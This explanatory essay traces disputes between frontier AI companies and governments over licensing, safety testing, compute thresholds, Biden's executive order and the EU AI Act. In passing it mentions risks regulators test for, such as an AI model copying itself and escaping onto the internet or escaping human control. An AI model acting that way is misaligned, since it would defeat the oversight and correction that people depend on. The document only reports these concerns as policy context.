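# Governments and frontier AI companies: why their disputes over regulation keep returning

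## What AI companies and governments each expect from AI

Frontier AI companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 these companies and the governments that oversee them have argued about licences, safety testing, military use, release dates and the speed of development. In most industries companies resist rules and governments press for them, but in frontier AI the roles often swap. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license powerful models, and Congress has not created one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asking for mandatory outside testing of the largest models and for a government power to block their release. Governments have also imposed rules that companies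 fought. The European Union placed duties on general-purpose models that several developers lobbied to soften, and the US Defense Department clashed with Anthropic over the terms on which the military could use its models.

The disputes keep returning partly because companies and governments differ on what they expect AI to do and how soon. Many company leaders expect superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, within a few years. Most officials plan for a very important technology that will arrive about as quickly as earlier ones did.

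### The argument for an intelligence explosion

AI companies expect AI to surpass people and then design still better AI, an idea about sixty years old. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than any human could, and that machine could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000. He welcomed the prospect, claiming that human survival depends on building one early (quoted on organism.earth).

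*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out that condition, which is the subject of much of today's argument about AI safety.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's reasoning so that a sceptic can see which step to deny. He writes AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

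1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

Good's point about machines designing machines supports the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to every line of the argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. A successful government ban on the research would be a defeater, so the argument applies only if nobody intervenes. Chalmers took "before long" in the argument to mean within centuries, and in 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. He also noted that the argument assumes that we can measure intelligence and compare it between systems.

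A separate argument concerns speed. Suppose engineers need two years of work to double the speed of a computer, and the engineers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The next takes one, because the engineers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would happen in that time. Chalmers says physics rules this out, but he saw no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit.

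Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the idea its popular name. At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he described the technological singularity as a point beyond which existing models of the future stop working, because minds greater than human ones drive events. He said he would be surprised if such minds appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He also argued that progress towards the singularity would continue even if every government in the world feared it. Each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage, he wrote, that a ban only ensures somebody else gets there first. American opponents of strict AI rules make much the same argument about China.

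The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2006), in *Reinventing humanity*, used "singularity" more broadly, for a period in which technology changes so fast that it alters human life irreversibly, as people merge with their machines. He based this on his calculation that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He expected strong AI around 2029 and machine intelligence that vastly exceeds biological intelligence by the mid-2040s. Good's argument that AI which improves AI would set off a feedback loop does not depend on Kurzweil's trend.

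### How the idea reached the companies

Universities mostly ignored this discussion. According to Chalmers, it took place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute, a small independent organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's 1965 proposal and gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

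The founders of DeepMind moved in these circles. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Shane Legg warned that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power. He and Demis Hassabis spoke at the institute's Singularity Summit in 2010, the year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. At the end of 2011, Legg wrote on his blog that his estimate for when human-level AI would arrive had a mean of 2028, barring something like a nuclear war.

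In February 2015, some months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed Good's argument at length. In a second post, he called on governments to regulate the technology. His call for regulation predates OpenAI, which counts against the simplest version of the charge that the company invented the danger to keep out competitors. It does not rule out a commercial motive, since he could sincerely believe in the danger and still profit from regulation.

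Jack Clark, one of the former OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic in 2021, wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that people might soon build a system smart enough to develop its own successor, "kicking off a process of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is the current name for Good's feedback loop. Clark called it hubris or insanity to think the technology carries no risk, but he also called building it one of the best ways for humanity to advance. Many people at the frontier companies hold both views, which often baffles outsiders.

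The idea's origins are not evidence for or against it. The philosopher David Thorstad counts a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers among its supporters, so most researchers have not endorsed it. But in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) reported that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on an event of this kind. He has come to doubt that it is the right discussion to have.

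### What company leaders now predict

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates three beliefs that people often hold together. The first is that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human. The third is that those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive, whereas electricity took decades. A person can accept any of these beliefs and doubt the next, as company leaders do.

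Their definitions also differ. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2023 Altman and two colleagues wrote that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he described in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten or more times human speed. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he put it a year or two away if current trends hold, and asked readers to imagine 100 million such geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy and 10 million to designing weapons. Clark has put the chance of fully autonomous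 AI research by the end of 2028 above 60%, according to the newsletter article *Recursive Self-Improvement*.

Not all of these people believe in the singularity. Altman embraced a softened form of the word in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that the takeoff had begun. Amodei rejected the Singularity by name in his 2024 essay, taking it to mean a world that changes completely within seconds or days. He argued that experiments take time, data run short, and laws and habits slow everything down. He expected powerful AI to compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. He has also denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" when he warns about jobs. But even his moderate forecast is extreme by the standards of most governments.

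### The argument over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders' differences turned into a public quarrel. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They reason that once statistics show self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths, and that the same would hold for medicine or disaster prevention.

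Mills attributed the consensus to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also collected public remarks by Amodei. He told the *New York Times* in February that people would want to turn things over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In his 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if that meant worse decisions.

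Rivals had already begun to object, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Elon Musk repeated his old prediction that humans will live alongside superintelligence the way pet Labradors live alongside people.

Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering free will. He thought the report had confused two questions. He wrote that letting AI govern society is a terrible idea, however efficient it might be, but that letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish is often desirable and would save lives. He would still slow or stop some automation, including AI that builds its own successors with too little human supervision. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on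 AI and free will*, Mills (2026) also quoted him accusing rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeat slogans about human control while building the same products as everyone else. An Axios spokesperson told Castro (2026), for *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, that the outlet stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction works well for the self-driving car but less well for the economy run by AI systems, because deciding who gets what is among the central tasks of government. However, he offered that economy only as a possibility and added that the systems could work from human values. Everyone involved also had a commercial interest, since Anthropic had listed its shares the week before and its critics compete with it for customers. The stated positions on the central question are nearly the same. Castro notes that Altman also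 called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei also had support outside Anthropic. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with Amodei against the slogans.

Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". He was speaking to voters already uneasy about AI, and some AI executives privately worried that talk of handing decisions to AI would make those voters more uneasy.

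### What officials answer for

Elected officials answer to voters, who mostly complain about AI's present effects. Castro cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data center in their community and 77% worried that data centers would raise electricity prices. Amodei sees the hostility to data centers as an outlet for wider economic fears. He may be right, but governors still have to deal with electricity prices.

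The desire for economic growth also discourages governments from regulating. A rule that delays a product costs firms money this year, and those firms can name the jobs and investment at stake. If the rule prevents a disaster, the official who wrote it gets little credit because nobody sees what was prevented.

The US Administrative Procedure Act requires most agencies to publish a proposed rule, take comments and give reasons, and courts strike down rules that they find arbitrary. Presidents since 1981 have also told agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules. An agency can do this for a risk with a record of accidents, but it will struggle to do it for a machine that does not yet exist and whose dangers experts rate anywhere from negligible to total. These procedures protect people from arbitrary power, but as a side effect they favour rules against harms that have already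 been measured.

Defence and intelligence officials have different incentives, because their job is to prepare for attacks that have not happened. But they too give more weight to threats they can attribute to a known adversary, and they tend to see a powerful AI model as an asset to acquire as much as a hazard to contain.

Anthropic's own history partly supports the cautious officials. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 his company already thought AI might one day help to make biological weapons or escape control, but could not say what form the danger would take or how to test for it. It feared that an early law would produce pointless paperwork and miss the real risks, so it asked for transparency rules first. If a company with its own safety researchers could not specify the rule, legislators had little chance of doing so. Amodei says officials became more willing to act after Claude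 Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, made the risk to banks and infrastructure concrete through its ability to find security flaws. He is an interested party, but his account fits what one would expect from officials who have to justify rules with evidence.

The same pressures can also produce sudden, heavy intervention. Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argued in a May 2026 essay that normal policymaking in Washington works so badly that governments put off the slow work of preparing society for new risks. Restricting a few AI companies is easier to justify than asking hospitals, utilities and software makers to change. So an administration that has refused to legislate may still issue an emergency order when a danger appears.

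Governments differ among themselves, as the companies do. California, New York and Illinois passed transparency laws for frontier developers, which Anthropic supported, but Congress passed no federal equivalent.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most developed case that superintelligence is not about to remake the world. If it were, the officials' caution would be a mistake. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, was the first statement of their case. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed almost everything. They argue that AI is a tool, that people can stay in control of it without drastic measures, and that its largest effects will take decades.

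Their main reason is that a model's ability in the laboratory is only the first stage of a longer process. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) describes four stages: models improve, companies turn them into products, some people adopt the products, and organisations rebuild themselves around them. The last stage is the slowest. When factories first got electricity, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric one and gained little. The gains came once they had rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line, which took forty years and required new training and new labour laws.

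Narayanan's group tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose steeply, but reliability, which includes whether a system succeeds at the same task every time, rose by only five or ten percentage points. He also notes that jobs have held up better than forecasters expected. Machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, but the number of translators has stayed roughly stable. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would almost disappear within five years, but their number has grown.

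He takes recursive self-improvement seriously but denies that the rest of Good's story follows from it. A company that announces a self-improving AI might mean a program that uses the old technique of trying thousands of small adjustments and keeping the ones that work. Or it might mean an AI that can replace the creativity of every AI researcher in the world. Even the second would not cure cancer by itself, because developing a treatment takes ten to fifteen years and requires trials on thousands of people. Amodei recognizes this obstacle too, but thinks that better drugs, simulation and reformed regulators could shorten the wait considerably. Much of the two men's disagreement is about how far such delays can shrink. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject an assumption that Chalmers made openly, that intelligence is a single quantity which can keep rising. They consider the usual conception of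 superintelligence incoherent.

Their case is weaker on deliberate misuse, which they accept needs a different argument. A criminal can use AI for an attack without the reorganisation a factory needs to adopt it. The journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts much of their economic argument, objects that AI develops dangerous abilities its makers did not foresee. Cars changed the world, he writes, but never turned themselves into fighter jets. He concludes that governments may need extraordinary powers over what companies release.

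Kapoor and Narayanan replied that an intervention is extraordinary when it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. By this test, the statute Amodei wants would be easier to defend than an emergency order with the same content, because Congress would have debated it. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that no single failure is fatal. Controls on nuclear weapons could work because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. In their view, AI has no such bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months. They do not oppose all early action, and think voluntary testing before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

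The advances of 2026 have not changed their minds, and Narayanan was still making the case on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) in October. But one of his arguments is weaker now than when he made it in July. He said then that language models seemed nowhere close to the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, with a few possible exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. In November Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the software that checked every step, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Narayanan can fairly reply that he always expected AI to do best where a computer can check the answer, and that proving a theorem does not change how a hospital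 is run. But he has to concede more about AI's creativity than he did in July. In any case, he had said that his whole framework holds only until something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern of earlier technologies, if that ever happens. Clark thinks recursive self-improvement is more likely than not by the end of 2028.

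## The 2023 request for licences and the Biden executive order

Officials and AI companies were already talking past each other when Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, quoted Altman's 2015 warning about the threat to humanity's existence. He then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare, and Altman replied about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry who was testifying beside him, told the senators that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that they should find out what was. Altman then said he feared the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", but did not say how.

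### What Altman asked for and what senators wanted

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, official transcript, 2024). The agency could take the licence away from a company that broke its safety standards. Those standards would include tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the results.

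Altman limited his licensing proposal from the start. When Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, pointed out that companies could be made to label AI-generated images without a licensing scheme, Altman agreed that licences were not for what models could do in 2023. He wanted them for artificial general intelligence, which he said might take a long time to arrive. He wanted the burden to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and he warned that a badly run agency could slow American industry while China caught up. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the hearing that Altman and other technology leaders welcomed some oversight but cautioned against heavy-handed rules.

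Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them. He summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, liked the licensing idea most. He argued that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, and that AI should have an equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Peter Welch of Vermont wanted an agency that would also cover social media, privacy and disinformation.

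Blumenthal was less sure. He wanted companies to test their systems and disclose the risks, pay for harm they caused, and avoid some uses altogether. He had spent most of his career in law enforcement, and he warned that the companies would "run circles around" a new agency unless it had its own scientists. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, thought agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. Marcus answered that a lawsuit can take a decade, and that existing law does little against, for example, a foreign government spreading a billion pieces of false information.

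Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for uses such as elections, and no regulation of the technology itself. Hirono saw that this would be difficult because the same general-purpose model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator who looks only at uses has no obvious basis for regulating it. The licence Altman proposed would have applied to the model regardless of its use.

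Most of the senators' questions were about harms they could already see, such as fake polling places, voice cloning, unpaid songwriters and failing local newspapers. Several regretted Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, and did not want to repeat it. Near the end, Altman said it was right to spend most of the day on current risks, but asked for time on more capable systems too.

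In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license advanced models and injured people could sue. Congress did not enact it.

### The promises of July 2023

The White House moved faster by asking companies for voluntary commitments, which President Biden announced on 21 July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to protect their models' weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, from theft. Finally, they agreed to share information about risks with each other and with governments, publish what their models can and cannot do, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images.

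Most of the promises covered only models more powerful than the best then available, so they did not apply to GPT-4. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulation on the same subjects came into force. The document set no penalty for breaking a promise and did not assign any official to check compliance. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in 2024.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average was 53% overall and 17% for protecting model weights. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their security, so a low score there may reflect secrecy more than neglect. Either way, a promise that outsiders cannot check is of little use to a government.

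### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Much of it dealt with discrimination, privacy, immigration and the government's own use of AI. Its reporting requirement mattered most to frontier companies.

A president cannot create a licensing agency without Congress, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950. Presidents mostly use the Act to put military orders at the front of a factory's queue. It also lets the government demand information from industry in order to judge whether the country can meet its defence needs, and the order used this power. Companies developing the largest models, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about:

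- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done about the dangers they found.

Until the government issued its own testing guidance, the red-team results had to cover help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself or spread. Altman had described similar tests to Kennedy.

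The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The Commerce Department could change all of these thresholds.

The order did not let the department stop a release. A company could report an alarming test result and put the model on sale anyway, although it would have to explain itself if something went wrong. That made the order much weaker than what Altman had asked for in May.

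The department began collecting information in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, which it expected to cover no more than fifteen companies, but it never finalized the rule. The filings were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how detailed they were or whether any official acted on them.

Republican lawmakers and business groups objected to the order's legal basis, arguing that Congress wrote the Act to keep factories supplying the military and that a president should not use it to supervise a civilian technology in peacetime. The administration could reply that the order only collected information, and that a model able to help design a weapon is relevant to national defence. The order was revoked before any court decided the question.

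### Why the order counted computation

Altman and Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, had discussed what should trigger the licence requirement. Altman said a threshold of computing power would be easiest, though perhaps not best, and would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to base the requirement on a model's capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents.

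The trouble with a capability threshold is that nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it. A company can estimate the computation beforehand. For the usual kind of language model the rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Each token costs about two operations per parameter to process, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

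Someone who knows only the hardware can make the same kind of estimate. If 20,000 leading chips of that period each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they would need about five months to reach 10^26 operations. A run of that size costs a great deal, so universities and small firms fell below the threshold, as did every model publicly known when Biden signed the order. The European Union later set its own threshold ten times lower.

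Computation also loosely tracks a model's ability. In his written statement for his next Senate hearing, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Altman says that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that rule, every tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of ability. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) defended computation as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. They did not think it should be the only basis for deciding what a company must do.

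Critics said the 10^26 threshold would become outdated. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) argued that the link between computation and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. One reason is that algorithms improve. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later using an eighth of the computation, which would fall below the threshold.

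Another reason is that much of the benefit from computation now comes after training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gives better answers when it reasons for longer. The order did not count the computation used for this reasoning. Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee in the same statement that OpenAI had shown how to make intelligence scale with the computation used to run a model, and that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year.

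DeepSeek, a Chinese company, soon gave the critics an example. Its R1 model performed about as well as o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model that, by the formula above, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train. That is about a thirtieth of the American threshold, so an American company could have built the same model without reporting anything.

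How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. If it only decides who has to file a report, officials can tolerate some misses and lower the threshold later. A licensing system would need a better criterion, because this one would exempt a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

### The order's end and the hearing of May 2025

Donald Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel the order, and the 2024 Republican platform repeated the promise. He revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and the day DeepSeek released R1. Three days later he told officials to review everything their agencies had done under the order and to undo anything that hindered American dominance in AI. No federal reporting duty replaced the order's. In 2026 the government resumed examining models before release under Executive Order 14409, but described the arrangement as voluntary.

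Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. Fortune (2025) described his audience as largely friendly and deferential. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican chairing the hearing, opened by attacking the Biden order for treating AI as "dangerous and opaque" and said that many in the industry had foolishly supported such paternalism. He later asked how harmful it would be for America to create a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process" like Europe's.

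"I think that would be disastrous," Altman said.

A licence is a form of prior approval, so this is hard to reconcile with Altman's advice to Kennedy two years earlier. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the hearing a notable shift in posture for Altman and some other industry leaders. Altman still supported some regulation. When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, and that "some policy is good". He supported a risk-based approach and outside testing, and asked for one light-touch federal framework in place of fifty state ones.

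The senators' positions had also shifted. In 2023 a senior Republican had pressed the witnesses to accept licences. In 2025 Schatz, a Democrat, said he did not think anybody, even on his side, was proposing European-style preapproval. Some of the contrast comes from the setting, because the 2025 hearing was held by a different committee and was about how to beat China, and Cruz had used the words "heavy handed" in his question.

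### Why Altman's answer changed

Altman's own explanation to Schatz was that regulation can easily go too far, and that he had grown more afraid of this "as I have learned more about how the world works". He had some new evidence. OpenAI was launching products late in Europe because of what he described as a long process before it could release a model. Chinese models had also improved, and he told Cruz that America's lead was "not a huge amount of time". Both developments increase the downside of making companies wait for permission.

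In 2023 Altman wanted licences for artificial general intelligence, and he was not sure how far off it was. In 2025 his written statement said OpenAI was confident of reaching it during Trump's time in office, and that it would create new risks. He called it a "weakly defined term", so he may have had a less capable system in mind than before. Even so, by his earlier argument, a shorter wait should have made licensing more urgent. New evidence may explain why he feared regulation more, but not why he stopped making the case for licences.

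The change of administration explains the tone of the hearing better. In January 2025 Altman had joined Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres, and he needed federal help with permits and electricity. A request for licences would not have persuaded Cruz and might have lost Altman goodwill. Other companies adjusted too. Microsoft had endorsed licences for the most capable models in May 2023, but at the 2025 hearing its president, Brad Smith, warned against preapproval requirements.

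Altman and OpenAI had already expressed reservations about regulation while Biden was president, so their change of position under Trump was not sudden. In May 2024 Altman told the *All-In* podcast that he still wanted an international agency to oversee testing of the most powerful systems, but that regulatory overreach made him nervous. That August OpenAI opposed a safety bill in California.

Commercial interest had also grown. By May 2025 more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, and OpenAI was reorganising its for-profit arm so it could raise more capital. *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing* (2025), an Associated Press report carried by PBS, described the company as in a furious race. A licence that delayed each release would have cost OpenAI far more than in 2023. Altman admitted to "talking my book a little bit" when he told senators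 how much it mattered for American companies to win on products.

Sceptics also see self-interest in the original request, since licences can protect a market leader from newcomers. Altman had asked the Senate to spare start-ups and open-source developers, which weakens that charge. But any rival trying to reach the frontier would still have needed a licence. A theory that explains both the request and the retreat by self-interest is hard to disprove. Self-interest is a better explanation for 2025, when the costs to OpenAI were specific and large.

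Most plausibly, Altman's worries about overreach grew during 2024, along with what OpenAI stood to lose, and Trump's return removed any reason to keep asking for licences. The two transcripts cannot prove this, because they record only what he was willing to say to two different audiences. Evidence of his motives would have to come from OpenAI's internal papers or its private dealings with officials.

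After the 2025 hearing, Schatz asked OpenAI in writing whether it still maintained the commitments it had made under Biden. In a reply printed by the Senate Commerce Committee, OpenAI said that it "continues to prioritize the safe, secure, and transparent development" of AI. Schatz then asked about separate promises that companies had made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. OpenAI answered directly that it remained committed to fulfilling them.

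## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

OpenAI could tell Schatz that it stood by its Seoul promises, but it faced no fine for breaking them. The European Union has turned similar promises into legal duties. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models directly and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, fine their developers.

### How general-purpose models entered the Act

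The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. The proposal regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few practices, put strict duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, and left most other uses alone. Montgomery of IBM later recommended much the same approach to the US Senate. General-purpose models did not fit this approach because they have no single use.

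EU laws need the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council, drafted an article that would have left general-purpose systems mostly outside the Act. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, lobbied to have them included. France took over the chair and in May 2022 proposed duties for general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. The practical argument was about who should carry the burden, since a small firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model cannot inspect how that company trained it.

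OpenAI lobbied against the broader versions of the rules. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had sent EU officials a paper in September 2022, in which it argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI said it had supported the aim of safe AI throughout. Its argument was a reasonable reading of a law that regulated systems according to their use, but it would also have left most of the duties with OpenAI's customers.

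On 24 May 2023, eight days after asking the Senate for licences, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act and would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, accused him of blackmail. On 26 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. His request for licences can be reconciled with his objection to the Act, because the licences were for future systems, whereas Parliament's draft would have covered GPT-4 and made OpenAI disclose copyrighted training material.

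Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, which included separate duties for what it called foundation models. Some of its members had written in April that they shared part of the alarm about very powerful AI. But most of the duties concerned data quality, copyright, energy use and fundamental rights, so preventing catastrophe was at most a secondary aim.

### Why France, Germany and Italy resisted

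In a September 2023 speech to the European Parliament, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted a statement by AI scientists and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two months later, the AI Act nearly failed because of a dispute over whether to regulate models at all.

France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for models at a negotiating meeting on 10 November, and Parliament's representatives walked out. In a joint paper, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Developers would publish descriptions of their models and follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The governments argued that the risks lie in how people use AI, and that untested rules for the technology itself would hold back European firms.

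France was now worried about Mistral, a Paris company founded in April 2023 that was its best hope of a frontier lab. Germany had its own AI company, Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was now a Mistral shareholder and adviser, warned that the Act could kill the company. President Macron said that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce or invent. France had changed its position since making its own proposal in 2022, which suggests that industrial policy influenced it more than any new view of the risks.

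Both sides cited Europe's dependence on American companies. Opponents of model rules wanted room for a European alternative. Supporters replied that without such rules, European firms would be held responsible for faults in American models they could not inspect. The opponents' argument weakened somewhat in February 2024, when Mistral announced that Microsoft would distribute its models and invest in the company, though Mistral could fairly answer that a young company needs computing power and customers, whatever their source.

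The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Parliament got binding duties, and the three governments got lighter rules for most models, relief for open-source developers and a code of practice to fill in the details. The heaviest duties applied only to the largest models, which the Commission said at the time were GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The negotiators wrote those duties to guard against catastrophe, but limited them to very few companies out of concern for competitiveness.

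### What the Act requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for regulators and the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation requirements.

Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the provider can contest this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its abilities and its number of business users. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which Biden's order did not cover, took nearly four times the European threshold. Training DeepSeek R1's base model took about a third of the threshold, so the further duties would apply to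 it only if the Commission designated it.

*Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) lists the extra duties in Article 55: conducting and documenting adversarial tests, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, protecting the model and its hardware against attack, and promptly reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

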